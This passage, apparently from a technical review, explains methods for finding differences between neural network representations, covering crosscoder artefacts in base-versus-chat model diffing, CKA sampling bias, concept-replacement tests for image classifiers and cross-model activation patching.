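To find out which failure has occurred, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations. The reconstruction ratio replaces h_base and h_chat with the crosscoder's reconstructions of them. The error ratio uses what the crosscoder leaves unexplained after latent j is removed from the reconstruction, so anything latent j could explain counts as error. In the example, the remaining errors are 0.4 and 1, so the error ratio is 0.4. The base reconstruction is zero, so the reconstruction ratio is 0. By contrast, a completely decoupled latent has a reconstruction ratio of 1 and an error ratio of about 0, because its base-only twin puts the concept into the base reconstruction.

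Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. The shrunken latent fails the second condition. A concept with strength 0.15 in the base model would pass, so a "chat-specific" concept can still be weakly present in the base model.

The ratios also combine strength with frequency. If a concept is either fully present or absent, β equals its strength multiplied by the share of the latent's active inputs on which the model has the concept. A ratio of 0.4 could therefore mean that the base model has the concept at 40% strength on all of those inputs, or at full strength on 40% of them.

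Latent Scaling is also limited because it measures only along c_j, the chat model's direction. If fine-tuning had rotated a concept to a direction at right angles to the old one, the ratio would be near zero and the concept would wrongly look new. The method is reasonable here because fine-tuning seems to leave many directions roughly in place. In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained, 90% of the shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions, but in the improved version described next, 61% did. The method would not work on two independently trained networks without first aligning them, because their coordinates may be unrelated.

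### L1 against BatchTopK

BatchTopK removes the penalty on length. For a batch of n inputs, it ranks all latent activations, each multiplied by ‖b_j‖ + ‖c_j‖, keeps the n·k largest and sets the rest to zero. Once a latent is selected, nothing pushes its decoders towards zero. In the shrinkage example, the decoders would be 1 and 0.4 and the score would be 0.8, so the latent would not count as chat-only. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared concept, because the two latents would take up two of the n·k places on every input where both models have the concept.

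Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used activations from layer 13 of 26 on web pages and chat conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. By the norm score, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134.

They then computed the ratios on 50 million tokens, using latents labelled "shared" as a reference because these should have high ratios. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped substantially with those of the shared latents, a sign of Latent Decoupling, and some error ratios reached about 0.5, a sign of Complete Shrinkage. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the error ratios were nearly zero and the reconstruction ratios did not overlap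 with those of the shared latents. Its norm score was also strongly correlated with the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87), so this simple score can be used in place of them.

The same pattern appeared in four other pairs of models. In the table, a "reported" latent has a norm score of at least 0.9, and a "false" one has a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: reported | L1: false | BatchTopK: reported | BatchTopK: false |
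|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, BatchTopK made no false reports only because it made no reports at all, although fine-tuning on medical text or reasoning problems presumably changed something. With a strict cut-off of 0.2, Latent Scaling found 13 latents specific to the medical model in the BatchTopK crosscoder, all of which the norm score had missed.

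The reason may be that BatchTopK favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, and so is selected over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. They tried selecting the active latents separately for each model, which produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones suffered from decoupling. There seems to be a trade-off here between removing false differences and finding subtle true ones.

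*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post by the same research team, therefore questions whether crosscoders should be the default tool. The team trained one sparse autoencoder on the chat model alone and another on the difference h_chat − h_base. Using Latent Scaling, they found many more chat-specific latents in both than in the crosscoder. The approach still depends on the choice of dictionary, since an autoencoder trained on the base model gave "chat-specific" latents that the team could not interpret.

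A latent's interpretability is a partial check on whether it is an artefact. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from examples, then tested whether the description picked out new examples. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the worst ratios scored clearly lower. Most of the 134 latents from BatchTopK were easy to interpret. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?", and others responded to false statements by the user or to requests for harmful instructions. Moving latents from one model's activations to the other's (discussed later) also supports the norm score for BatchTopK but not for L1.

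### Old concepts in new places

Even with BatchTopK, a chat-only latent need not represent a new concept. In the refusal example, the correct three-latent dictionary includes a latent for dangerous requests. Its base direction is zero because the base model doesn't represent refusal on those inputs, but its chat direction is the same one that both models use for refusals in stories. Fine-tuning has connected an existing concept to new inputs, and the crosscoder reports this as a chat-only latent.

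Latent Scaling can't distinguish a newly learned latent from an existing one that fires in new contexts, because it uses only inputs where the latent is active. Crosscoders have no mechanism for making this distinction either, which Minder and colleagues list as a significant limitation.

Some evidence suggests that concepts do move in this way. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, in some cases almost exclusively so, whereas decoupling alone would usually make them fire together. The models seem to encode those concepts alike but use them on different inputs.

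Such a difference is real and may well affect decisions, but it would be wrong to describe it as a concept that the base model lacks. Comparing each chat-only direction with every base direction in the dictionary, as in the search for pairs, would catch some of these cases if the dictionary has a base latent for the concept.

### Too few neurons or too few inputs

Other comparison methods have different weaknesses, and the amount of data affects nearly all of them. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) shows that CCA and CKA systematically underestimate the similarity between two representations when researchers can record only a small share of the neurons in a brain region.

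Both measures depend on a representation's main axes. In a small sample of neurons, axes with a lot of variance change little, while weaker axes mix together and no longer resemble the originals. This mixing produces a measured difference that comes entirely from sampling. Kang and colleagues showed this on a ResNet-18 by comparing a layer's activations with random mixtures of the same layer's neurons. CKA fell as the number of mixtures decreased.

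A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. For N random mixtures of this kind, CKA between a layer and its own sample is roughly

1 / √(1 + D/N),

where D is again the effective number of dimensions. If D is 50, then 50 mixtures give a CKA of about 0.71 and 500 give about 0.95. Someone who compared a recording of 50 neurons with a model and got 0.71 might conclude that the two differ, when a perfect match would have scored no higher.

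Kang and colleagues propose a correction that assumes the variances along the true axes fall off according to a power law. They estimate the rate of decay from the sample, then undo the blending that this rate implies. The correction works only for the stronger axes, because a small sample loses the information about the others, and only if the power law is roughly right.

We can record every neuron in an artificial network, so we are more often short of inputs than of neurons. With too few inputs, CKA can report spurious similarity, while a method that has to learn a map between the models can report spurious differences because it lacks the data to learn the map. The simplest control in either case is to compare a model with itself using the same number of neurons and inputs, and to add data until the result stops changing.

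### Dictionaries and the maps between them

Learned dictionaries are not unique. If A ≈ UW, then A ≈ (UM)(M⁻¹W) for any invertible matrix M. Requirements such as sparsity or non-negative coefficients rule out most of these alternatives, but usually not all, and training can produce a different one when the random seed changes. In an example from Kondapaneni and colleagues, one dictionary combines a dog's ears and snout in a single concept, while another has a separate concept for each.

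Suppose ears and snout vary independently and by the same amount. The combined concept then correlates at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with each of the separate ones. If we match concepts by their highest correlation, the combined concept has no good counterpart in the other dictionary. This could happen even if both dictionaries came from the same model.

Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore use a regression, which works as follows:

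1. Learn a dictionary for Model 1 and record each concept's coefficients on a set of image patches.
2. Fit a linear map from all of Model 2's activations to those coefficients, with an L1 penalty so that it uses few neurons.
3. Apply the map to new images and compute the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients.

In the dog example, the regression can predict the combined concept perfectly by adding Model 2's ears and snout concepts, so the information no longer has to match any single concept in Model 2's dictionary. In a comparison of the two methods on four pairs of models, direct matching gave lower similarity scores than regression for most concepts, so some of the differences it reported were artefacts of the matching.

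The regression can also be too weak. Kondapaneni and colleagues set the weight of the L1 penalty to 0.1, and raising it lowered the similarity scores because the regression could then use fewer neurons. Doubling the concepts per class from 10 to 20 disproportionately increased the number of dissimilar ones. They trained the regressions on 80 to 3,200 image patches, depending on the class, and the input representations had as many as 2,048 numbers, for a ResNet-50. With 80 patches, a concept could look absent just because the regression had too few examples to find it.

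A stronger map can hide a real difference. A large neural network trained to predict the coefficients could compute a barred tail from any representation that preserved enough detail of the image, even if Model 2 had no such concept. A linear map is a sensible compromise when the comparison is at the last hidden layer, because the model's own head can also use only linear combinations of that layer's activations.

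As a control, Kondapaneni and colleagues also predicted each model's concepts from that model's own activations. These predictions would be perfect if the dictionary and the regression lost no information. They were clearly better than predictions from the other model's activations, which shows that the regression can work. However, some vision transformers had important concepts that were hard to predict even from their own activations. For those concepts, a low score when predicting from the other model isn't good evidence that the other model lacks them.

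None of this removes the dependence on the seed. The practical control is to learn several dictionaries with different seeds and trust only the differences that recur. Results also vary between setups. In an independently trained crosscoder for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, 265 of 16,384 latents (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained. The two also differed in size and in whether the training text included the special tokens that mark chat turns, so the seed is only one possible reason for the gap. Both crosscoders showed signs of shrinkage and decoupling.

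### Null comparisons

A more general control is a null comparison, which applies the same method to two models that don't differ in the relevant respect. Whatever difference the method reports between them is the background level for the comparison we care about.

Kondapaneni and colleagues did this with ResNet-18 classifiers trained on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs. Two classifiers that differed only in their random seed had highly similar concepts. They then compared one of these with classifiers whose training differed more and more:

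- Leaving 169 classes of water birds out of the training data produced only slightly more dissimilar concepts, even though accuracy on the full set of birds fell from 34% to 25%.
- Adding photographs of cars to the training data produced many more dissimilar concepts, in both directions. Some that only the car-trained model had were quite specific, such as the racing stripe on a Shelby Mustang.
- Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, produced the most.

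One would hope for this ordering, and the seed comparison gives a baseline for the others. The water bird result suggests that the method may not be very sensitive. It could also mean that the network learned most of the features it needed from the remaining birds, and that something other than missing concepts lowered its accuracy.

In a second experiment, Kondapaneni and colleagues fine-tuned DINO and MAE, two vision transformers that had learned from images by different methods, on the bird photographs. The average concept similarity between the two models was 0.80, and it was 0.80 again when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with another seed. Two copies of DINO fine-tuned with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.89.

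More than half of the gap between 0.80 and 1 appears even when the pretraining is identical. Without the null comparison, we might attribute the whole gap to the different pretraining. The two DINO models in the null comparison started from the same pretrained weights, and repeating the pretraining with a new seed would probably have lowered their similarity further.

The averages don't show whether a particular concept is an artefact. Kondapaneni and colleagues note that individual concepts change with the seed, while the overall relationship between the models stays the same. The blue jay's tail, a concept that DINO has and MAE represents poorly, would need its own check. If two DINO models often predict each other's concepts as poorly as MAE predicts the tail, the poor match is little evidence of how DINO and MAE differ.

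Testing a crosscoder on two exact copies of a model can't reveal the flaw in the L1 loss described above, even though any model-specific latent it found would be false. Minder and colleagues start training with the same encoder and decoder weights for both models. Because the copies' activations are also identical, b_j and c_j receive the same updates, so the two directions stay equal throughout training and the crosscoder passes automatically. A more informative null is the placebo fine-tuning that Ciaperoni and colleagues ask for, which changes the model a little but leaves the behaviour of interest unchanged.

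### Searching through thousands of latents

Modern dictionaries are so large that even a low error rate can produce many false differences. A test that wrongly flags 1% of shared latents as model-specific would flag about 737 in a dictionary of 73,728 shared latents, more than five times the 134 found with BatchTopK for Gemma. A researcher who picks the most interpretable of these will have a convincing list whether or not the models differ.

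Neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and an analysis that didn't correct for the thousands of locations tested reported active brain tissue. A similar check for neural networks is to run the interpretability method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the results look much the same as for a trained network, they aren't evidence of anything the trained network learned.

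A sparse autoencoder can find interpretable latents even in a language model with random weights. Such a model still turns different words into different vectors, so the autoencoder can learn latents that respond to particular words or groups of words. These latents may be interpretable because the text itself has structure and the random network preserves some of it.

I think the dictionary describes the random network correctly, since the network's activations really do separate the words. But this limits what interpretability can show. A latent that responds to false statements by the user is better evidence of learning than one that responds to a single word, because it is harder to get from the text alone. Model diffing, though, is meant to find what is new in the chat model. The base model has also learned a great deal, so even this latent could easily pass the comparison with random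 weights without being new.

The placebo fine-tuning run fits that question better. Researchers would repeat the whole procedure on several such runs, including the selection of the most interesting latents, and count the latents that score above 0.9 in each. If the placebo runs usually produced around 100 such latents, the 134 chat-only latents in the real comparison would be weak evidence that chat training had added anything. If they produced two or three, most of the 134 would probably be due to chat training.

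## Do decisions change when one model's concept is replaced by the other model's version of it?

A difference that remains after these controls is real, but the models' decisions may not depend on it. Kondapaneni and colleagues designed a test of this for image classifiers. They replace the coefficients of one of Model 1's concepts with the closest approximation they can make from Model 2's activations, then run Model 1's head to see whether the output changes. The test is part of a larger method, Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts (RSVC), which first finds the concepts and scores their similarity and importance.

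### Finding and comparing concepts

RSVC compares two classifiers one class at a time. For the class "barbell", it starts from images that Model 1 labels "barbell", including mislabeled ones, so that the concepts also cover the model's mistakes. Kondapaneni and colleagues take 100 such images, cut each into 16 patches of 64 × 64 pixels, and enlarge every patch to the network's input size. A patch is more likely than a whole photograph to show only one thing. The networks were trained on random crops, so enlarged patches are not unusual inputs.

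RSVC records the activations just before the head and factorises them as A₁ ≈ U₁W₁, with ten concepts. For ResNets, whose activations at this layer are never negative, both matrices contain only non-negative numbers. For vision transformers, RSVC uses the class token, the head's input, and allows negative numbers in the directions but not in the coefficients.

The same steps give ten concepts for Model 2, based on the images that Model 2 labels "barbell". RSVC then pools the two sets of images, keeps the directions fixed, and recomputes each model's coefficients on all the patches. Kondapaneni and colleagues then run the L1-regularised regression described earlier, fitting it five times on different parts of the data and averaging the weights. The resulting correlation is the cross-model concept similarity if the predictions come from Model 2's activations, and the same-model concept similarity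 if they come from Model 1's.

A concept that Model 2 can't predict matters little if it hardly affects Model 1's output. RSVC measures a concept's importance with integrated gradients, a method that people usually apply to pixels. It starts with all of a patch's coefficients at zero and raises them together to their actual values in 30 steps. At each step it measures how fast the output for the class rises with the coefficient uᵢ. The importance of concept i is then

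uᵢ × (average slope along the way).

At the last hidden layer, a class's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its slope with respect to a concept's coefficient is the same at every step. That slope is wᵢ·g, the dot product of the concept's direction wᵢ and the class's output vector g. For example, a concept with a coefficient of 0.9 and a slope of 4 adds 3.6 points to the score for "barbell".

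### The replacement test, line by line

For each of Model 1's ten concepts, the test does the following:

1. Copy Model 1's coefficient matrix U₁.
2. Replace column i, which holds the coefficients of concept i, with the values predicted from Model 2's activations.
3. Multiply the edited matrix by W₁ to rebuild the activations.
4. Run Model 1's head on the rebuilt activations.
5. Record the label with the highest score.

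A baseline run repeats these steps but fills column i with the values predicted from Model 1's own activations. The run with Model 2's values differs from the intact network for three reasons. Ten concepts can't reproduce the activations exactly, the regression is imperfect even when its input is Model 1's own activations, and Model 2's activations may lack the concept. The first two reasons also apply to the baseline, so comparing the two runs comes closer to isolating the third.

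Kondapaneni and colleagues compare the runs in three ways:

- **Activation distance:** the average distance between the two sets of rebuilt activations.
- **KL divergence:** the average divergence between the two sets of outputs.
- **Match accuracy:** the share of inputs that get the same label in both runs. Despite the name, it doesn't measure whether either label is correct.

Suppose that for one patch, Model 1's activations predict a coefficient of 0.85 for a concept and Model 2's predict 0.35. The rebuilt activations differ by −0.5 times the concept's direction. If the concept has a slope of 4 for "barbell" and 1 for "dumbbell", the barbell score falls by 2 and the dumbbell score by 0.5. The lead of "barbell" over "dumbbell" shrinks by 1.5, so the label changes if the lead was smaller than 1.5. If the slope were the same for every class, the replacement would change neither the probabilities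 nor the label.

The test replaces Model 1's concept with a prediction from Model 2's activations, which is only loosely "Model 2's version" of the concept. When Model 2's activations contain nothing useful, the regression predicts the average coefficient for every patch, which erases the concept's variation. Otherwise, the prediction combines whatever related features Model 2 has. For example, one ResNet-50 concept responds to volleyball players with their hands near the net. Kondapaneni and colleagues looked at the ResNet-18 neurons that contributed most to its prediction and found one that responds to balls high in the air and to the edges of nets, another that responds to athletes in indoor gyms, and another that responds to close-ups of nets with hands in the frame. ResNet-18 may have no volleyball-player concept at all, only related features that the regression combines into a rough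 substitute.

### Results for four pairs of models

Kondapaneni and colleagues ran the test on four pairs of models. ViT-S is a small vision transformer and ViT-L is a large one. Accuracy is measured on ImageNet in the first three rows and on bird photographs in the last.

| Pair | Main difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | Size | 70.6% and 79.8% |
| ViT-S and ViT-L | Size | 81.3% and 85.8% |
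| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | Architecture | 79.8% and 81.3% |
| DINO and MAE | Pretraining | 71.2% each |

Most concepts had a cross-model similarity above 0.6. Many low-similarity concepts also had low importance, especially in the ResNets. Every model pair except DINO and MAE had several concepts with low or medium similarity and at least moderate importance.

The replacement results are scatter plots, with one point per concept, of the three outcomes against the drop in similarity from the same-model to the cross-model value. Activation distance grew as similarity fell. KL divergence also grew for important concepts, but for unimportant ones it stayed near zero however poor the prediction was. Changes in the labels depended on both similarity and importance. These trends roughly held for all four pairs, but Kondapaneni and colleagues do not report a slope, a correlation or a typical share of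 changed labels.

Some of these results follow from how the measures are defined. The activation distance for a patch is the gap between the two predicted coefficients multiplied by the length of the concept's direction, so poorer predictions almost inevitably increase it. A concept's importance and its effect on the class score both depend on wᵢ·g, so replacing an unimportant concept can rarely have much effect. But the results for important concepts could have been different. Similarity is a correlation over all patches, and it might have been low only because of errors on patches where the concept hardly matters. Replacing even an important concept would then have had little effect on the output, but the rising KL divergence is evidence against this.

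For DINO and MAE, replacing a concept lowered the similarity less than in the other pairs but changed the outputs by about as much. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that these models are more sensitive to changes in a concept, and say that either the pretraining or the dataset could be responsible. The dataset seems a plausible cause because many bird species look alike. If the scores of the top two species are close, a small change in one coefficient is enough to swap them.

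### Hands lifting weights

In RSVC's comparison of ResNet-50 with ViT-S, one of the ResNet's important concepts for the barbell class is hard to predict from the transformer's activations. To find out what the transformer is missing, Kondapaneni and colleagues look at three groups of patches: those with the highest actual coefficients, those whose coefficients the regression most underestimates, and those whose coefficients it most overestimates. The top patches alone could be misleading because the regression minimises squared errors, which favours fitting the largest coefficients. Both models may then have the same top patches even if their coefficients are unrelated on all the others.

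The top patches show hands and arms lifting barbells, often with the uprights of a squat rack in view. ViT-S's predictions are too low for patches with hands, people and squat racks, and too high for patches that focus on weight plates. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that ViT-S does not represent hands lifting barbells. GPT-4o described the groups in much the same way when they showed it the top patches and the over-predicted ones.

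GPT-4o's description supports their reading of the pictures, but it can't establish what the concept responds to. Squat racks and hands often appear together, so "squat rack in use" would fit much of the same evidence. Comparing patches that show hands without a rack and racks without hands would help distinguish the two readings.

A missing concept doesn't necessarily make a model worse. ViT-S has important concepts that ResNet-50 lacks, and it is slightly more accurate on ImageNet. One of these concepts responds to strawberries mixed with other fruit, and its similarity is among the lowest of any concept whose replacement noticeably changed the outputs. Kondapaneni and colleagues caution that dissimilar concepts don't imply worse performance, because there are many correct ways to decide what an image shows.

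### Does the missing concept explain the disagreements?

The replacement happens entirely inside Model 1. If Model 1's output changes, this is evidence that it uses the part of the concept that Model 2's activations can't supply. The test doesn't add the concept to Model 2 or use Model 2's labels.

Suppose one classifier recognises barbells by the hands around the bar and another by the length of the bar. The length doesn't show whether anyone is holding the bar, so the second model can't predict the hands concept. Replacing the first model's hands concept with the second model's prediction of it might change an image's label from "barbell" to "dumbbell", even though both original models label the image "barbell". The changed label doesn't explain a difference between the models' decisions, because they agreed until the replacement was made.

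The blue jay example shows what a test of explanation would need. Model 1 decides by the barred tail (t), and Model 2 adds its coefficients for the wing pattern (p) and open sky (s). With 100 photographs in the proportions below and no L1 penalty, the best linear prediction of t from Model 2's representation is 0.2 + 0.8p − 0.2s.

| Photograph | Number | t | Predicted t | Model 1 | Model 1 after replacement | Model 2 |
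|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay in foliage | 40 | 1 | 1 | blue jay | blue jay | blue jay |
| Bluebird in foliage | 40 | 0 | 0.2 | bluebird | bluebird | bluebird |
| Blue jay, wings hidden | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | blue jay | bluebird | bluebird |
| Bluebird against open sky | 10 | 0 | 0 | bluebird | bluebird | blue jay |

The similarity is 0.82. Ten labels change, so the match accuracy is 90%. Neither number shows whether the tail explains any disagreement, so we have to compare the changed labels with Model 2's. Before replacement, the models disagree on 20 photographs. Replacement makes Model 1 agree with Model 2 on the ten with hidden wings, doesn't change its labels for the ten with open sky, and causes no new disagreements. The missing tail therefore explains half of the disagreements.

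The same check would work on real classifiers:

1. Collect new images that the two models label differently.
2. Replace one concept in Model 1 with the values predicted from Model 2.
3. Count how often Model 1's new label is the one that Model 2 actually gave.
4. Subtract the count from the baseline run.
5. Repeat the replacement on images where the models agree, and count the new disagreements.

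The published test compares Model 1's labels only with its own baseline. The check would also have to use whole photographs, because the disagreements we want to explain are about whole images. The rows of RSVC's matrices are patches, so match accuracy is computed from the labels for enlarged pieces of an image.

Even if many of Model 1's labels changed to Model 2's, that wouldn't prove that the concept explains their disagreement. If there are only two classes, any label that changes on a disputed image must become Model 2's label. Matches can also be uninformative with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because models that stop calling something a barbell will often choose the same similar-looking class. One control is to disturb a different concept of similar importance by the same amount. Another is to use predictions from a third model that gives Model 1's label on the disputed images. If those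 predictions also move Model 1 towards Model 2's labels, the missing concept probably doesn't explain why Models 1 and 2 disagree.

The check should add little computing time for anyone already using RSVC. Comparing ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 20 hours on one graphics card, and computing the importance scores took more than half of that time. As of June 2026, the public code from Kondapaneni and colleagues covered this pair and an experiment on an artificial concept, but the other comparisons were still on its to-do list. Repeating the barbell comparison would therefore take some extra programming.

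### What the ten concepts leave out

The replacement test runs Model 1's head on rebuilt activations, which omit everything the ten concepts don't capture. The baseline omits the same part, so the omission doesn't affect the activation distance. But it can affect whether a label changes, because that depends on how far ahead the top class is.

Suppose the original activations put "barbell" 2 points ahead of "dumbbell", with 0.5 points coming from the ten concepts and 1.5 from the remainder. A replacement that lowers the score for "barbell" by 1 point changes the label in the rebuilt network, where the lead was 0.5. In the real network, "barbell" would still be 1 point ahead. If the remainder instead contributes more to "dumbbell", a replacement can change the label in the real network but not in the rebuilt one. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction error varies between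 models and may explain some of their similarity results.

A simple remedy is to keep the original activations and add only the difference between the two predictions, multiplied by the concept's direction. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses a similar approach to delete concepts within one model. It removes the concept's direction from the original activations, and compares this with deleting the concept's coefficients and rebuilding the activations. It also measures a concept's importance by its effect on the margin between two particular classes, such as beagle and English foxhound. This measure suits disagreements better than RSVC's importance score, because a concept that raises the scores of both candidate labels equally doesn't affect which of them the model chooses.

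Replacing one concept at a time can also miss a combined effect. If the predicted label's lead is 1 point and three replacements each reduce it by 0.4, no single replacement changes the label, but all three together do. One of RSVC's main conclusions is that differences between models come largely from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance acting jointly. This is plausible given how many such concepts there are, but testing it would require replacing them together.

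If the regression can't predict the hand concept from ViT-S's class token, then ViT-S's head can't read that concept directly. ViT-S may still encode hands in its patch tokens, or in the class token in a form that a linear map can't recover. The failed prediction therefore doesn't show that ViT-S lacks the concept entirely, though the conclusion about hands and barbells might suggest this.

A successful prediction also doesn't show that Model 2 has a matching concept of its own. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes translation from concept consistency. Translation means that one model's concepts can be used to reconstruct the other's activations, while consistency means that matching concepts have the same coefficients in both models. In experiments with sparse autoencoders on three vision models, training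 for translation alone gave a translation score of 0.73 and a consistency score of 0.22, and training for consistency alone gave 0.14 and 0.60. RSVC's regression is closer to translation than to consistency.

Their benchmark also tests whether interventions transfer from one model to another. In one test, they choose concepts to delete in Model 1 so that a probe loses one ability and keeps another, then delete the corresponding concepts in Model 2 and check whether the effect is the same. Unlike the replacement test, this test intervenes in both models. But it measures the accuracy of probes that the researchers trained, so it doesn't show why the models' own labels differ.

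### Changing the image instead

Painting the hands out of the barbell photographs may not remove the concept of hands from a model's activations, so checking which model then changes its answer may not show which one relies on hands. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the pixels showing a concept, such as the sea in pictures of ships. The model still gave 96% of the altered images their original label, and the concepts were still present in its activations, apparently because the model inferred them from the rest of the image.

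A ResNet might likewise infer the hands from the position of the bar. The label would then stay the same when we edit the photograph but change when we replace the coefficient. Editing the photograph tests whether the decision depends on visible hands, while replacing the coefficient tests whether it depends on the internal concept we named after them.

### Differences that the top images hide

Naming a concept and replacing it both depend on the dictionary capturing the relevant difference. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) give an example where the concepts' top images hide that difference. They trained a small network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s and compared the version after one pass through the data (94% accurate) with the version after five (98%). Non-negative matrix factorisation gave both versions nearly the same top images for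 all three concepts. The differences were in smaller coefficients, on digits that the weaker version was unsure about. A replacement test might still detect them because it uses every coefficient, but a name based on the top images would be wrong.

Their alternative, RDX, skips the dictionary and looks for groups of images that are close together in one model but not in the other. For each image, it ranks all the others by distance in each model, then divides the difference between a pair's two ranks by the smaller rank. A pair with ranks 1 and 101 gets a difference of 100, while a pair with ranks 500 and 600 gets only 0.2, so the method focuses on images that at least one model places close together. It then clusters these differences to find the groups. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) has since used the same calculation to train one model to imitate another.

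RDX may find differences that RSVC misses, but it produces groups of images, which have no coefficients to replace. Its main score measures how often two images from a group are closer together in one model than in the other. This is evidence that a difference exists, but not that the models use it to make decisions.

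## How much of the behavioural gap closes when activations are moved between models?

Fine-tuning seems to leave many of a model's directions roughly in place, so researchers can often copy activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version without the kind of regression that Kondapaneni and colleagues needed. Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations during its forward pass and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The replacements usually come from the same model run on a different text, but in cross-model activation patching they come from a different model run on the same text. If the output moves towards that of the model that supplied the activations, those activations account for part of the difference in behaviour.

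### Moving attention heads into Llama

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of moving activations between models to explain a side effect of training. Two copies of the language model Llama-7B, fine-tuned on arithmetic, had also become better at tracking which object was in which box. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F" and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B gave the right object 66% of the time, and the two fine-tuned models, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, did so 82% of the time.

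The researchers first looked for the responsible attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information from one position in the text to another. In Llama, 72 heads alone reproduced the full 66% when the researchers set all the others to their average outputs. Some of these heads compute the position of the right object, others pass the position on to the end of the prompt, and the last group, the Value Fetchers, uses it to look up the object. The same 72 heads have the same functions in the fine-tuned models, where they reach 72–73% on their own.

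Prakash and colleagues then ran Llama with the outputs of one group of heads replaced by the fine-tuned model's outputs on the same prompt. Patching the Value Fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Patching the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. They concluded that fine-tuning had improved an existing mechanism rather than built a new one.

The Value Fetcher result is limited evidence about where the improvement lies, because the output of these heads is more or less the answer itself. If fine-tuning had improved only the earlier heads, which find the position, Goat's Value Fetchers would attend to the right position more often without having changed themselves, and copying their output into Llama would still transfer the right answer. The patch shows that the difference passes through these heads, but it may arise earlier, and the gain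 from patching the position heads suggests that some of it does. Swapping Goat's Value Fetcher weights into Llama while keeping Llama's own inputs would distinguish a change in the heads themselves from a change in what they receive.

### The KL-gap experiment

A patch can also move individual latents. Minder and colleagues did this with their crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B, where latent j has the activation f_j and the directions b_j (base model) and c_j (chat model). Both models read the same conversation up to layer 13. For a chosen set S of latents, the patched activation is

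h_S = h_base + Σ f_j (c_j − b_j), with the sum running over the latents in S.

This vector replaces the chat model's activation at layer 13, and the later layers run on it. The outcome measure is the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model. The share of the gap that S closes is 1 − KL(S)/KL(None), where None means no latents are added.

Three conditions give the reference points. Here r_base and r_chat are the crosscoder's reconstructions of the two activations.

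| Condition | Activation at layer 13 | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| None | h_base | The whole gap at this layer |
| All | h_base + (r_chat − r_base) | The part of the difference that the dictionary captures |
| Error | h_chat − (r_chat − r_base) | The part that the dictionary misses |

The layers after the patch belong to the chat model in every condition, so the gap leaves out whatever fine-tuning changed in those layers. Those changes seem to matter. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes replacing the base model's layers one after another with the chat model's. The model began to follow instructions once half of its layers had been replaced. When asked who had trained it, it claimed at early stages to be ChatGPT by OpenAI, and it correctly named Gemma and Google only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. A patch at layer 13 can't test differences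 of this kind.

Minder and colleagues measured the gap on 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. They reported averages over full responses and over the second to tenth tokens. With no latents added, the KL divergence was more than three times as high on these early tokens as over full responses. One likely reason is that the models are given the preceding part of the chat model's response at each token. Once a response has begun as a refusal, even a base model can predict how it will continue.

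Adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% on the early tokens, and the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results. The Error condition did slightly better than All over full responses, but more than twice as badly on the early tokens. The dictionaries therefore capture much of what determines how a response opens, but the part they fail to reconstruct matters at least as much for the response as a whole, so the latents give an incomplete picture of what chat training changed.

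All and Error can each close more than half of the same gap because the KL divergence isn't proportional to the distance that remains. For small changes to the activations, it grows roughly with the square of the change. If the dictionary captured exactly half of every difference vector, All and Error would each leave a quarter of the divergence and close 75% of the gap. By the same approximation, closing 59% leaves √0.41, or about 64%, of the effective distance. So closing 59% of the gap in output probabilities doesn't mean removing 59% of the representational difference.

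### Which latents close the gap?

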